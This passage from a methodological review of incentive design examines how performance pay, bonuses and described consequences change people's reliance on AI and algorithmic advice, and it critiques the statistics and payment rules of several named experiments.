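A measure of reliance could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose someone's belief moves from 80 to 85 percent after an AI estimates 90 percent. The weight of advice is 5/10, or 0.5. If the same person shades every report one fifth of the way towards 50 percent, they report 74 and 78 percent, and the weight of advice is 4/16, or 0.25. The measured influence of the AI is halved, although it changed the person's beliefs just as much.

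Experimenters can avoid much of this by doing what Danz and colleagues did in their most successful condition, where they stated the prize, told people that accuracy gives the best chance of winning it, and offered the formula on request afterwards. One participant in 60 asked for it. This is compatible with Hullman and colleagues' advice to explain the scoring, because people reporting a probability need to know only that honesty gives the best chance of winning, while people choosing between accepting an answer and solving the case need to know the actual amounts.

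Paying for beliefs by an elaborate rule may not be worthwhile in online experiments. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an experiment in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another incentive-compatible method with asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. The theoretical advantages of the paid methods did not always produce better data. However, Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which payment improved reports.

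### Putting a price on advice

Asking people how much they value an AI's advice encourages careless answers, and asking them to bid for it encourages them to bid low in the hope of a bargain. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, participants state the most they would pay for the advice, and a computer then draws a price at random, so the amount they state does not set the price. If the price is no higher than the amount they stated, they buy the advice at that price. If it is higher, they pay nothing and decide alone.

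Leaving effort aside, advice that raises a participant's chance of being right from 60 to 80 percent on a question worth £1 is worth 20p to them. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50p. If they state 30p, they will overpay whenever the price falls between 20p and 30p. If they state 10p, they will miss a good purchase whenever it falls between 10p and 20p. Either mistake happens one time in five and costs them 5p on average when it does, so the best answer is 20p.

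As with quadratic scoring, though, participants lose little by misstating the value, only a penny on average for a 10p error. Camerer and Hogarth describe a study by Irwin and colleagues in which higher stakes left the average valuation under this method unchanged but halved the standard deviation, so small stakes may add more noise than bias. At a stake of 6p a question, the same advice would be worth only 1.2p, and researchers could learn very little from the stated prices.

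Participants may also pay for reasons other than accuracy, such as to save themselves work or to satisfy their curiosity about what the AI will say, and they may still ignore the advice they buy. Measuring reliance therefore requires recording what they do with the advice.

### Paying people to solve cases themselves

All of these rules pay the same for a right answer whether it came from the participant or the AI. Holstein and colleagues tried paying more for the participant's own. If a participant earns an extra bonus for choosing to solve a case and getting it right, the bonus offsets the cost of effort exactly when it equals

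c / P(self right)

where c is the effort cost. Someone who is right 85 percent of the time and values the effort at 1p needs an extra 1.2p. After that, they do best to follow whichever answer is more likely to be right. If the bonus is any larger, it becomes worthwhile to solve cases that they should leave to the AI.

Holstein and colleagues divided 180 participants into three groups of 60 and gave them five minutes to label 30 images. Each screen showed the image, the AI's label, the AI's confidence in one of four bands, and any bonus on offer. Participants who chose to solve the image themselves went to a second screen with 16 categories, where they could no longer see the AI's label. The baseline group earned 6p for each right answer. The static group earned 3p for each right answer, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves, so someone who accepted every AI label could earn no more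 than 90p. The dynamic group also earned 3p for each right answer, plus 6p if they had solved the image themselves and it was one of the 15 for which the AI's confidence was below 50 percent. The most anyone could earn was £1.80 in every group, so the experiment tests the effect of what the money depends on and can't show what higher stakes would do.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
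|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Images finished, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right, images where people do better than the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Right, images where the AI does better than people | 81% | 84% | 87% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers, including on images where the AI was better. On those images, the acceptance rate fell from 73 percent to 30 percent under the static bonus and to 52 percent under the dynamic one, but accuracy didn't fall. One likely reason is that many participants chose to solve the image themselves and then entered the AI's label anyway.

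Holstein and colleagues call this gaming, and the static bonus made it profitable. They assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds, so someone who solved everything would finish 15 images in five minutes, while someone who accepted everything would finish all 30. If both strategies were 50 percent accurate, they would earn the same when a solved image paid double, so the bonus was set at 3p, making a correct answer worth 6p if solved and 3p if accepted. But participants in the static group solved most of their images and still finished 27 on average, or about 11 seconds each, so the bonus was too generous. A participant who is right 85 percent of the time and values the effort at 1p would average 4.1p an image by solving, compared with at most 3p by accepting, even if the AI was certain to be right. Anyone who remembered the AI's label could also double the reward by choosing to solve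 and entering that label.

Copying can't explain all of the 45 percent. People who look carefully at an image will often agree with a correct AI, and a group that solves more images has more opportunities to do so. One participant described being fairly sure of an answer, seeing that the AI agreed, and solving the image to collect the bonus. That person thought about the image, but the researchers paid extra for a decision that would have been the same without the bonus.

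The accuracy results are much less certain than the change in behaviour. Holstein and colleagues report that the differences of about one percentage point between the groups are highly significant, with t-statistics of 5 and 6. But they also estimate these differences at about a tenth of a standard deviation, which with 60 people in each group should give a t-statistic of about 0.5, well short of the 2 that researchers usually require. Even the seven-point gain from the dynamic bonus on images where people do better is only a quarter of a standard deviation, which should give a t-statistic of about 1.4. The fall in acceptance is more than a standard deviation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

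Its exact size is doubtful, though, because Holstein and colleagues gave the most weight in their average to participants whose acceptance rate was close to 0 or 100 percent. Before they capped the extremes, someone who accepted one answer in 30 counted nearly eight times as much as someone who accepted half. This is probably why the static group's overall rate of 13 percent is lower than its rates on the study's three types of image, which ranged from 15 to 30 percent.

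The dynamic bonus is worth testing further for organizations that want their staff to check an AI, although people offered it reported a higher mental load and finished fewer images. A bonus for independent work is a poor way to pay participants in a study of how far people rely on AI, because it rewards them for avoiding the behaviour under study.

### How much to pay

Camerer and Hogarth's review of studies outside AI research suggests that introducing performance pay changes average results more often than raising it does. Multiplying an existing bonus by 2, 4 or 20 rarely brought a gain similar to that from introducing one. The most common result overall was no change in the average. Their sample was informal, and they counted results instead of pooling them, so they may have missed effects too small for single studies to detect.

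Higher pay often reduced the spread of answers even where the average stayed the same, mostly because fewer answers were extreme. Experimenters studying reliance should therefore examine the spread as well as the average. For example, higher pay might leave the average acceptance rate at 50 percent while reducing the number of participants who accept everything without looking.

As with Ho and colleagues' crowd workers, money helped most where effort improves the answer. Libby and Lipe (1992), one of the studies in the review, had people learn a list of 28 checks that an auditor might look for. Some got a flat $2, and others got 10 cents for each item they remembered and a chance of $5 for finishing in the top five. Those paid per item spent about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items, against 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. When people only had to recognize the items on a new list,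 paying per item made little difference, with 16.3 against 15.8.

Extra pay also cannot do much when participants already get nearly everything right. In a pilot, an experimenter can test whether there is room for improvement by making some participants spend longer on each case and seeing whether their answers get better.

In some studies pay worsened performance, and one of these resembles an experiment on AI advice. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict which of 20 students had won honours, based on the students' grades. Participants had a simple formula that was right 70 percent of the time, and were warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66 percent right. Those who earned 10 cents a trial were more likely to abandon it, and got 63 percent right. The difference is small and the pay was token, but the overconfidence argument predicts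 a difference in this direction.

Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which raising the stakes had eliminated people's errors, though critics of experiments that show such errors often argue that enough money would do so. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues raised the stakes for students in Nairobi to more than a month's income. Participants took longer over their answers but improved little or not at all on most of the classic errors. Effort may help more in checking an AI's answer than in solving a problem that people don't know how to approach. Still, researchers can't assume that large sums would remove overreliance.

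Paying too little can also lower performance. In *Pay Enough – Or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) paid 160 students in Haifa 60 shekels each to attend and gave them 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a test for university applicants. Some earned nothing more, and others earned an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each right answer. Students offered 0.1 shekels, about three US cents, did worse than students offered no bonus. Those offered 1 or 3 shekels did best, and the two groups scored about the same.

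According to Dessi and Rustichini (2011), Gneezy and Rustichini favoured the explanation that people read the payment rule as a sign of what the activity is for. Students given only a fixed fee may have felt that they owed effort in return. A tiny bonus for each answer turned the test into poorly paid piecework.

The researchers also asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would receive 1 shekel for every question that another student answered correctly. They could pass on 0.1 shekels of it as a bonus or pay nothing. The vast majority chose to pay the bonus, giving up a tenth of their income for worse performance. Experimenters who add a few pence to a flat fee could be making the same mistake.

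It is uncertain whether this applies to crowd workers. The Haifa students had come for a generous fee, while people who do small paid tasks every day probably see each task as piecework from the start. Six pence an answer may motivate them only weakly without discouraging them.

No single amount is right for every experiment, but the break-even stake is a starting point. For 20 seconds of effort and a ten-point advantage over the AI, it is 50p, so an experimenter could set the high stake at £1 and ask about ten cases instead of 30. If 100 participants got 85 percent right, their bonuses would total £850, compared with £153 for 30 cases at 6p. An experimenter who can't afford that could use shorter cases, which need smaller bonuses, but the results would be less informative about decisions that take real effort.

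Camerer and Hogarth thought that journals should stop rejecting studies merely because they didn't pay for performance. A referee who objects should have to cite evidence that money matters in that kind of task, and researchers could defend unpaid data by citing evidence that it doesn't. Where the evidence is mixed, researchers should test more than one level of pay. The evidence on reliance on AI is mixed, since few of the studies in Kaur and colleagues' review varied the payment and the results of those that did disagreed.

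### Checking that participants felt the stakes

Participants can forget a bonus they read about only once, ten minutes earlier. Holstein and colleagues showed the bonus on every screen. In a memory experiment by Kahneman and Peavler (1969), which Camerer and Hogarth describe, people knew whether a right answer to each item would earn 1 cent or 5. They remembered 18 percent of the 1-cent items and 55 percent of the 5-cent items. Some of that gap may come from people neglecting the 1-cent items to save effort for the others, so mixing stakes within a session is likely to produce a bigger effect than giving each person a single stake. For probability reports, the reminder should mention the prize and the value of honesty but omit the numbers that misled Danz and colleagues' participants.

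A comprehension test should ask people to apply the payment rule, for example by working out what they would earn if they accepted a wrong answer. Holstein and colleagues assigned people to groups before the test and excluded anyone who failed it twice, so a more complicated rule could have excluded more people and left its group with more able participants. Researchers should report how many people failed in each group, or test everyone on all the rules before assigning them.

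Measuring effort helps explain a null result. Response time is the easiest measure online, and researchers can also record which information people open. In the laboratory, they have used pupil dilation and heart rate. Awasthi and Pratt (1990), another study in the review, found that paying $2.42 for each correct judgment raised the time people took from 4.2 to 5.7 minutes, while the share who made errors fell only from 46 to 41 percent. People clearly responded to the money, but for most of them the extra work didn't help much. If time had not changed either, the bonus might have been too small, or participants might already have been working as hard as they could.

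An experiment with one level of pay can't separate the effect of the stakes from everything else about the task, so it needs at least two, ideally one below the break-even stake and one well above it. If the break-even stake is 50p, comparing 6p with 12p will probably show no effect. Only the amount should differ between levels. Camerer and Hogarth criticize a study in which paid students estimated probabilities with an average error of 0.04, against 0.07 for unpaid ones, because only the paid students had heard how the researchers would score them. The explanation may have helped them more than the money did.

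Each group also has to be large. According to figures on the website Decision Science News, the median student in the Haifa experiment answered 24 questions correctly at 0.1 shekels and 37 at 1 shekel. That effect is big, but at each of the two higher rates the best student answered 34 more questions correctly than the worst. People may differ just as widely in how they use an AI's advice, and with 40 people in a group, it would be easy to miss a pay effect half as big as the one in Haifa.

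All of this depends on participants believing they will get the money. Crowd workers can't see the researcher or the draw, and they may well doubt a £20 prize more than a 20p bonus. That would shrink the difference they perceive between two pay levels without the researcher noticing. It helps to pay the base fee promptly, fix the winning question before the session and reveal it at the end, and ask participants afterwards whether they expected to receive the bonus. Researchers must then pay what they promised and report how much they paid. Holstein and colleagues' participants earned an average of 81p in bonuses, less than half of the £1.80 on offer.

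## What happened when experimenters raised the pay

Higher pay has led people to rely more on an algorithm's advice in some experiments and less in others. Either change can be an improvement, because participants who want the money should rely more on advice that is better than their own judgment and less on advice that is worse, if they can tell the difference. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing how much participants could earn, how good the advice was, and what they knew about it.

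### Paying people who had a good formula

*Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) reports the experiment on predicting honours mentioned earlier. Participants paid 10 cents a trial tended to abandon a formula that was right 70 percent of the time, and did three percentage points worse than unpaid participants. If the 10 cents was paid for each right prediction, someone who applied the formula to all 20 students could expect to earn $1.40, and the average paid participant earned $1.26.

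Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, got the same result when people predicted bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Camerer and Hogarth connect both findings with a review of nearly a hundred field studies by Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), which found that simple formulas predicted better than experts in fields such as law and medicine. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that money makes people work harder, and that in these tasks the extra work consists of adding their own judgment to a formula that does better without it. This remains an interpretation, because Arkes and colleagues did not measure effort directly.

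The effect is also small, at three percentage points, which over 20 students is a little more than half a student per person. Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the studies where pay hurt performance to be controversial, and suggested that researchers interested in incentives start by trying to replicate them.

Some older experiments point the other way. Participants bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on, for example a red one that comes on 60 percent of the time or a green one that comes on otherwise. Always betting on red wins 60 percent of the bets, and betting on red only 60 percent of the time wins 52 percent. Most people bet on red between 60 and 100 percent of the time. Siegel, Siegel and Andrews (1964) and Castellan (1969), both in Camerer and Hogarth's review, found that higher pay moved people closer to always betting on red.

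Always betting on red is much like always following a formula that is right 60 percent of the time, yet money helped in one case and hurt in the other. This may be because people stray from the best policy for different reasons. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their bets on the lights because betting the same way every time is boring, and that they put up with the boredom when varying their bets costs them more money. Someone who overrules a formula probably thinks they can beat it, and a bonus doesn't correct that belief.

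Accounting researchers have asked similar questions about professionals. Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997), in *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids*, studied auditors planning an audit. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, found that 118 audit practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. This increase may be the blame effect that McLaughlin and Spiess modelled, since an auditor who followed the aid can point to it in court.

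### Paying people to price apartments

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, found that financial incentives made people rely more on an algorithm's advice. They asked 1,489 people, about 25 years old on average, to estimate the prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Participants gave an estimate after seeing each listing, and about two thirds of them then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Roughly a third of the sample earned a fixed sum, a third earned more for better estimates, and a third competed in a tournament.

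The algorithm was trained on about 12,000 Vienna listings and estimated prices far better than the participants did. When Greiner and colleagues predicted the true prices from the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first estimate, the coefficients were about 0.85 and 0.05. Participants who wanted to be accurate should therefore have moved nearly all the way to the algorithm's estimate.

Compared with fixed pay, performance pay raised the weight of advice by about 0.10, and the tournament raised it by about 0.07. Among people who got advice only from the algorithm, the effect of performance pay was largest on the first apartment, at 0.14, and was still 0.09 on the last five.

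The model of a rational participant doesn't predict this. In that model, money should affect people who answer before seeing the advice only by improving their own answers, which would lower the weight of advice. Performance pay made participants spend about six seconds longer on the first estimate, but those estimates were not significantly more accurate. More thought about the advice can't easily explain the result either, since participants spent less than a second longer on the revision.

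People may stick with their own number partly for reasons other than accuracy, such as pride or a wish to do the job themselves. Raising the pay for accuracy would then make them give up more money by acting on those reasons. Camerer and Hogarth explain several older findings this way. For instance, people dividing a sum between themselves and a stranger usually keep more of it when the money is real than when it is hypothetical, as if they valued looking generous but would give up only so much money for it.

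Some participants read that the algorithm also drew on five people who knew the Vienna property market. Under fixed pay, they put 0.09 more weight on its advice for the first apartment than participants who had not read this. For them, performance pay added only about 0.03, so the description and the money seem to have been partly substitutes.

Greiner and colleagues also split the sample by overconfidence. Performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.08 among the 641 people they classed as overconfident and by 0.15 among the other 348. The effect was still positive in the overconfident group, which is some evidence against the argument that higher pay leads overconfident people to trust themselves more. However, Greiner and colleagues' participants had to commit to an estimate before they saw any advice, so they had already had the chance to use their own judgment. Participants in Arkes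 and colleagues' experiment could show what they knew only by departing from the formula.

### More weight on good advice, but no clear gain in accuracy

Participants on performance pay followed excellent advice more closely, but their final estimates were not significantly better. The simplest reason is that the expected gain was small. Greiner and colleagues estimated it by simulating final estimates from each person's first estimate and the average weight their group gave the advice. In the simulation, performance pay reduced error by about 6 percent as much as seeing advice did. The tournament's effect was even smaller and not significant.

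In the real data, people differed widely in their first estimates and in how much weight they gave to advice, which makes a gain of that size hard to detect. The average weight also doesn't show where people used the advice. Suppose a participant's first estimates are €10 away from the advice on one apartment and €100 away on another. Adopting the advice only on the first apartment leaves them €100 away from it in total, while adopting it only on the second leaves them €10 away, but the average weight is 0.5 in both cases. If pay mainly made people adopt advice that was already close to their own estimate, the weight would rise and the error would hardly change.

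This explanation came after the fact, and the evidence for it is mixed. Greiner and colleagues ran three such simulations, and the results differ for the tournament and for advice that participants thought was partly human. Experimenters who care about accuracy should in any case choose a sample large enough to detect a change in accuracy, because one large enough to detect a change in the weight of advice may be much too small to detect the resulting improvement.

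### Taking money away for errors

In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), Haduong and Smith threatened participants with losses. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each hotel review was genuine or written to deceive, saw a model's verdict, and judged the review again. The model was right 86 percent of the time on its test set, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and they didn't tell the workers how accurate it was.

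Forty workers expected a fixed payment. Another 45 heard that they could earn bonuses on top of their base pay of $5. The potential bonus was $2 for eight "high-stakes" reviews, minus 80 cents for each error, and $1 for eight "low-stakes" reviews, minus 10 cents for each error. Haduong and Smith actually paid everyone the same $5 bonus.

The experimenters concluded that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high. The workers' accuracy does little to support this, since it was 48 percent under fixed pay and 49 percent under performance pay, no better than guessing. However, the rate at which workers switched their answer after seeing the advice rose from 11.6 to 16.3 percent.

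On high-stakes reviews, workers adopted correct advice more often than those on fixed pay and resisted wrong advice about equally often. On low-stakes reviews, they resisted wrong advice less often. High stakes therefore reduced underreliance in this experiment but left overreliance about the same. Haduong and Smith write that pressure reduced overreliance, but they cite the rate at which people adopted correct advice, which measures underreliance.

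Even the gain in adopting correct advice is doubtful. The reported p-value is 0.008, but the effect size is a rank-biserial correlation of only 0.023. This means an observation from the high-stakes reviews would rank above one from the fixed-pay group about 51 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A difference that small can't be significant with 85 people. The test probably treated every decision as a separate observation, although decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

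The two levels of stakes also differed less than they appear to. Someone who is right 48 percent of the time makes about four errors in eight reviews, and three errors use up the $2, so only about one such worker in eight would keep any of it. Averaged over the possible results on the other seven reviews, getting one more high-stakes review right was worth about 10 cents to this worker, the same as on a low-stakes review. To someone who was right 80 percent of the time, one more correct high-stakes review would have been worth 57 cents. Workers received no feedback, so some may have believed they were that accurate, and to them the high stakes would have felt high.

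In a second experiment with 76 workers, the model's verdict came with an explanation that highlighted the words behind it. Performance pay no longer made workers significantly more likely to adopt correct advice. On low-stakes reviews, workers on performance pay again resisted wrong advice less often than those on fixed pay. Workers seem to have found the explanations persuasive whether or not the verdict was right.

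### A bonus that the AI alone couldn't earn

Johnson (2026), also titled *Raising the Stakes*, tripled the bonus and found more overreliance. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in creatures made of blocks, using pictures presented as X-rays. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list. Participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then diagnosed the same 40 again in a different order with an AI's recommendations. People in pilot studies had not noticed the repetition. The AI was right on 28 of the 40, or 70 percent.

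In the low-stakes group, participants could earn a £1.50 bonus, which shrank if they got fewer than 75 percent right and disappeared at 60 percent. In the raised-stakes group, the bonus was £4.50, and it shrank if they got fewer than 90 percent right and disappeared at 75 percent. The table assumes that the bonus shrinks in proportion to the drop in accuracy between the two thresholds.

| Share of X-rays right | Low-stakes bonus | Raised-stakes bonus |
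|---|---|---|
| 60% | £0 | £0 |
| 70%, by always following the AI | £1.00 | £0 |
| 75% | £1.50 | £0 |
| 80% | £1.50 | £1.50 |
| 90% | £1.50 | £4.50 |

The low-stakes group earned 25p for each right answer beyond 24, up to 30, and the raised-stakes group earned 75p for each one beyond 30, up to 36. A participant who always followed the AI would have earned two thirds of the low bonus and none of the raised one. People in the raised-stakes group could therefore earn a bonus only by catching some of the AI's mistakes. They had a chance to learn how often it made them when they practiced on 20 X-rays, 14 of which the AI got right.

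Participants in the raised-stakes group took significantly longer over each X-ray than the low-stakes group did, but they were no more accurate and agreed with wrong recommendations more often. When participants had diagnosed an X-ray correctly on their own and the AI got it wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42 percent of the time in the low-stakes group and 33 percent in the raised-stakes group. That difference falls just short of significance (p = 0.054) in a sample of 52.

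Johnson also reports that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the paper's estimates support a weaker claim. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer tripled the odds that a participant would keep a right answer when the AI was wrong (an odds ratio of 3.09). Raised stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, which brings it to about 1. So under raised stakes, taking longer neither helped people resist wrong advice nor made them more likely to accept it.

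The larger bonus may not have caused any of this, because the story changed along with it. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and saw a warning on the screen, while the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and its treatment carried little risk. Someone who fears missing a fatal illness has a reason to call doubtful X-rays diseased, and if the AI's mistakes were mostly false alarms, that person would agree with more of them. The payment rule is another possible explanation, because a participant who thought 75 percent was out of reach had no financial reason to look for the AI's mistakes.

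The raised-stakes group may not have cared more. Both groups rated the importance of the diagnoses at a median of 5 out of 5, so either the money and the story didn't affect how important the diagnoses seemed, or the scale couldn't show an increase.

### Advice designed to be wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants on Prolific six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text so that a language model would make up an answer, and the model they used almost always did. Participants could decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". In two experiments without money at stake, participants without AI declined 36 and 44 percent of the questions, while those who could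 ask the AI declined 6 and 3 percent.

Three further experiments, with 2,508 people, tied pay to accuracy for half of the participants. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. These stakes were small, but not trivial next to the base pay of 30p. In Study 2, the researchers explained the payment rule once and asked people to rate their confidence after each answer. In Study 3, they repeated the rule beside every question and dropped the confidence ratings. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it. Each cell of the table gives the result without money at stake, then with it.

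| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times people asked the AI, of six | 5.4 → 4.9 | 5.3 → 4.5 | Shown to all |
| Declined, with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Right, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Declined, without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| Right, without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |

When money was at stake, people with AI asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but it didn't do so significantly in any of the three studies.

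With money at stake in Study 3, people made 0.74 fewer requests each, gave about 0.33 more right answers and declined about 0.37 more questions. The last two changes total 0.70, nearly as much as the drop in requests, so it looks as though people who stopped asking mostly either knew the answer or admitted that they didn't. They could also have looked answers up online, which is a concern in any unsupervised study that pays for correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people did so.

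Under this payment rule, answering a question makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and few people had a chance that high. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing, but if the rates in the table are all shares of six questions, the average participant with AI lost 36 to 39 cents over the whole task, and the average participant without it lost 3 to 8 cents.

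People with AI kept answering because they thought they were right. In Study 2, with money at stake, their average confidence was 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people without AI. Someone who really has a 74 percent chance of being right gains about 5 cents on average by answering, and would still do better to answer at £10 a question. Larger stakes could get people to say "I don't know" again only by making them doubt the advice or check it, and neither is easy when the question is about a film they don't have in front of them.

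Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the AI was usually wrong, trusting it can't have been sensible delegation. But participants didn't know that the questions had been picked to make the AI fail. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5 and other recent models, all of them missed the hardest one but were often right on the rest. A person who uses such models could reasonably expect a right answer, so some of the overreliance here was a sensible choice that led to a wrong answer. The strongest evidence that people deferred too much is that, without money at stake, people with no AI got about 28 percent of the questions right and people with AI only about 9 percent. Many of those with AI must have replaced answers they knew, or could have guessed, with wrong ones.

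Shaw and Nave (2026), as summarized by Marcoccia and colleagues, call this kind of deference "cognitive surrender." They secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this pattern. In the film experiments, too, money reduced the damage from wrong advice, but most of it remained.

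### Sorting the results

Two other experiments add little because their results conflict. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found no effect of the amount at stake on how far people trusted a model, while *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* found that rewards affected overreliance. The table sorts the remaining results by the features that should matter in theory.

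| Experiment | Which was more accurate? | Could effort help? | How people learned of the stakes | Effect of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkes and colleagues; Ashton | The formula | Probably not | Payment for performance | Followed the formula less, did slightly worse |
| Greiner and colleagues | The algorithm, by far | Longer work didn't improve first estimates | Performance pay or a tournament | Gave the advice more weight |
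| Haduong and Smith, without explanations | Neither | No sign of it | A loss for each error | Switched answers more often, equally accurate |
| Johnson | The AI was right on 70% | Possibly, as the symptoms were visible | A threshold bonus and a deadlier illness | Accepted more wrong advice |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | The person | Mainly by looking things up | 10 cents either way, with reminders in Studies 3 and 4 | Asked less, more answers right |

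If people knew how good the advice was, pay should push them towards whichever source is more accurate. The apartment and film experiments fit this prediction. The honours and bond experiments contradict it, because pay pushed people away from the better source. The block-creature experiment does too, at least on the X-rays that people had diagnosed correctly alone. The hotel reviews can't test the prediction, because neither the workers nor the advice did better than chance. The prediction looks stronger if the larger experiments count for more. The two experiments that fit it had 989 people with advice and 2,508 people in all, while Johnson had 52.

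The column on effort can't be tested, because none of the five rows contains a task in which harder thinking clearly produced better answers. This is a serious gap, because the cost-benefit model predicts that pay has the largest effect where effort helps. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* used mazes, which people can solve with effort, and that may help explain why rewards mattered there.

The experiments conveyed the stakes in such different ways that it is hard to say what difference this made. The closest comparison is between Studies 2 and 3 of Marcoccia and colleagues. Among people with AI, money raised the share of declined questions by less than one percentage point in Study 2, where the researchers explained the rule once, and by six points in Study 3, where they repeated it beside every question. The reminders may well explain the larger effect, but the researchers also dropped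 the confidence ratings in Study 3, and those ratings may have encouraged people to guess.

The results divide by the timing of the advice at least as clearly as by anything in the table. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, as with the apartments and the hotel reviews, higher stakes made them rely on it more. When advice could replace their own thinking, as with the formula and the film questions, higher stakes made them rely on it less. This makes sense if people are most tempted to follow advice when it saves them work, because pay then gives them a reason to do the work themselves. The block creatures are an exception, since participants saw the AI's recommendation straight away in the second round and the raised-stakes group still accepted more wrong advice. Haduong and Smith's second experiment is another, since people answered first but those on performance pay switched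 slightly less often than those on fixed pay. Nobody predicted this pattern, and with so few experiments some feature was bound to fit most of them.

Most of these experiments also compared some money with none. Haduong and Smith compared a smaller sum with a larger one in their hotel-review experiment, but the two sums were worth about the same to a typical worker. Johnson also compared two sums, in the block-creature experiment, but the illness changed along with the pay. A cleaner test would use one task in which effort helps, tell participants how accurate the AI is, and vary only the pay and whether the AI is better or worse than they are. It would need many more people than most of these studies had. Marcoccia and colleagues calculated that they needed 648 participants to detect a small interaction between money and access to AI, about twelve times as many as Johnson analysed.

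## Creating consequences without money

Judges, pilots and auditors have some reasons for taking care that paying participants does not reproduce. Their mistakes may hurt strangers or themselves, and someone may demand an explanation. Experimenters have tried to create these pressures, mostly by describing them and sometimes by simulating them, but participants often faced much milder pressures than the scenario suggested.

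### Described harm

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students in Wolfsburg, Germany, to imagine running a business. Each student read about one service and decided whether a computer program or human experts would provide it. The program succeeded 70 percent of the time and the experts 60 percent. Students earned €2 for coming and another €4 if the service succeeded, and they drew from a pack of ten cards to determine whether it did. Choosing the experts therefore cost students 40 cents on average, whatever the service was.

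| Service | How grave students rated it, 0 to 10 | Chose the program |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Arranging dates | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

Fifty-one percent chose the program for the three services with more serious consequences, compared with 71 percent for the other three (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion, because people rejected the better option most often where failure would do the most harm. But the patients and passengers were hypothetical, and the students had the same €4 at stake in every case.

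The students' gravity ratings explain only about half of the difference the experiment found. Each extra point of gravity lowered the share choosing the program by 3.9 percentage points, and the two groups of services were about 2.5 points apart, which accounts for a difference of about 10 percentage points. Noise in the ratings would make this estimate too low, but the services also differ in other ways. People are used to computers forecasting the weather, for example, while it is hard to imagine anyone using a driving service that fails three times in ten.

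Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) accept this criticism in the working paper *When it really matters*, having heard it at two conferences and from a journal referee. For example, students might simply dislike self-driving cars. The published version, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), describes a new experiment that changes only the consequences. The 150 students imagined managing a large company and chose between the advice of an experienced consultant, who was right 60 percent of the time, and that of a computer program, which was right 70 percent of the time. For half of the students, a bad decision would slightly reduce the company's sales and profit, and for the other half it could destroy the company. All students earned €1 if the decision succeeded, so choosing the consultant lowered their expected earnings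 by 10 cents.

Seventeen percent of the students chose the consultant when little depended on the decision, compared with 31 percent when the company's survival depended on it (p = 0.056). The difference was larger among the 99 business students, 12 percent against 36 percent (p = 0.008), perhaps because the situation was more familiar to them. The other 51 students leaned the opposite way: 7 of 23 chose the consultant when little was at stake, and 6 of 28 when a lot was. Such small groups can differ by chance, but the overall result comes entirely from the business students.

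Saragih and Morrison, by contrast, found that people were more willing to take an algorithm's advice when the decision mattered more. They gave 218 people hypothetical decisions about taxi routes, films, restaurants, medical treatment, savings and escaping a bush fire. The algorithm's past record was either as good as a human expert's, better, or far better. People rated how significant each decision was and how likely they were to take the algorithm's advice over the expert's. The effect of significance was clearest when the algorithm's record was far better.

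| Experiment | What people did | Average cost of choosing the human | Effect of higher described stakes |
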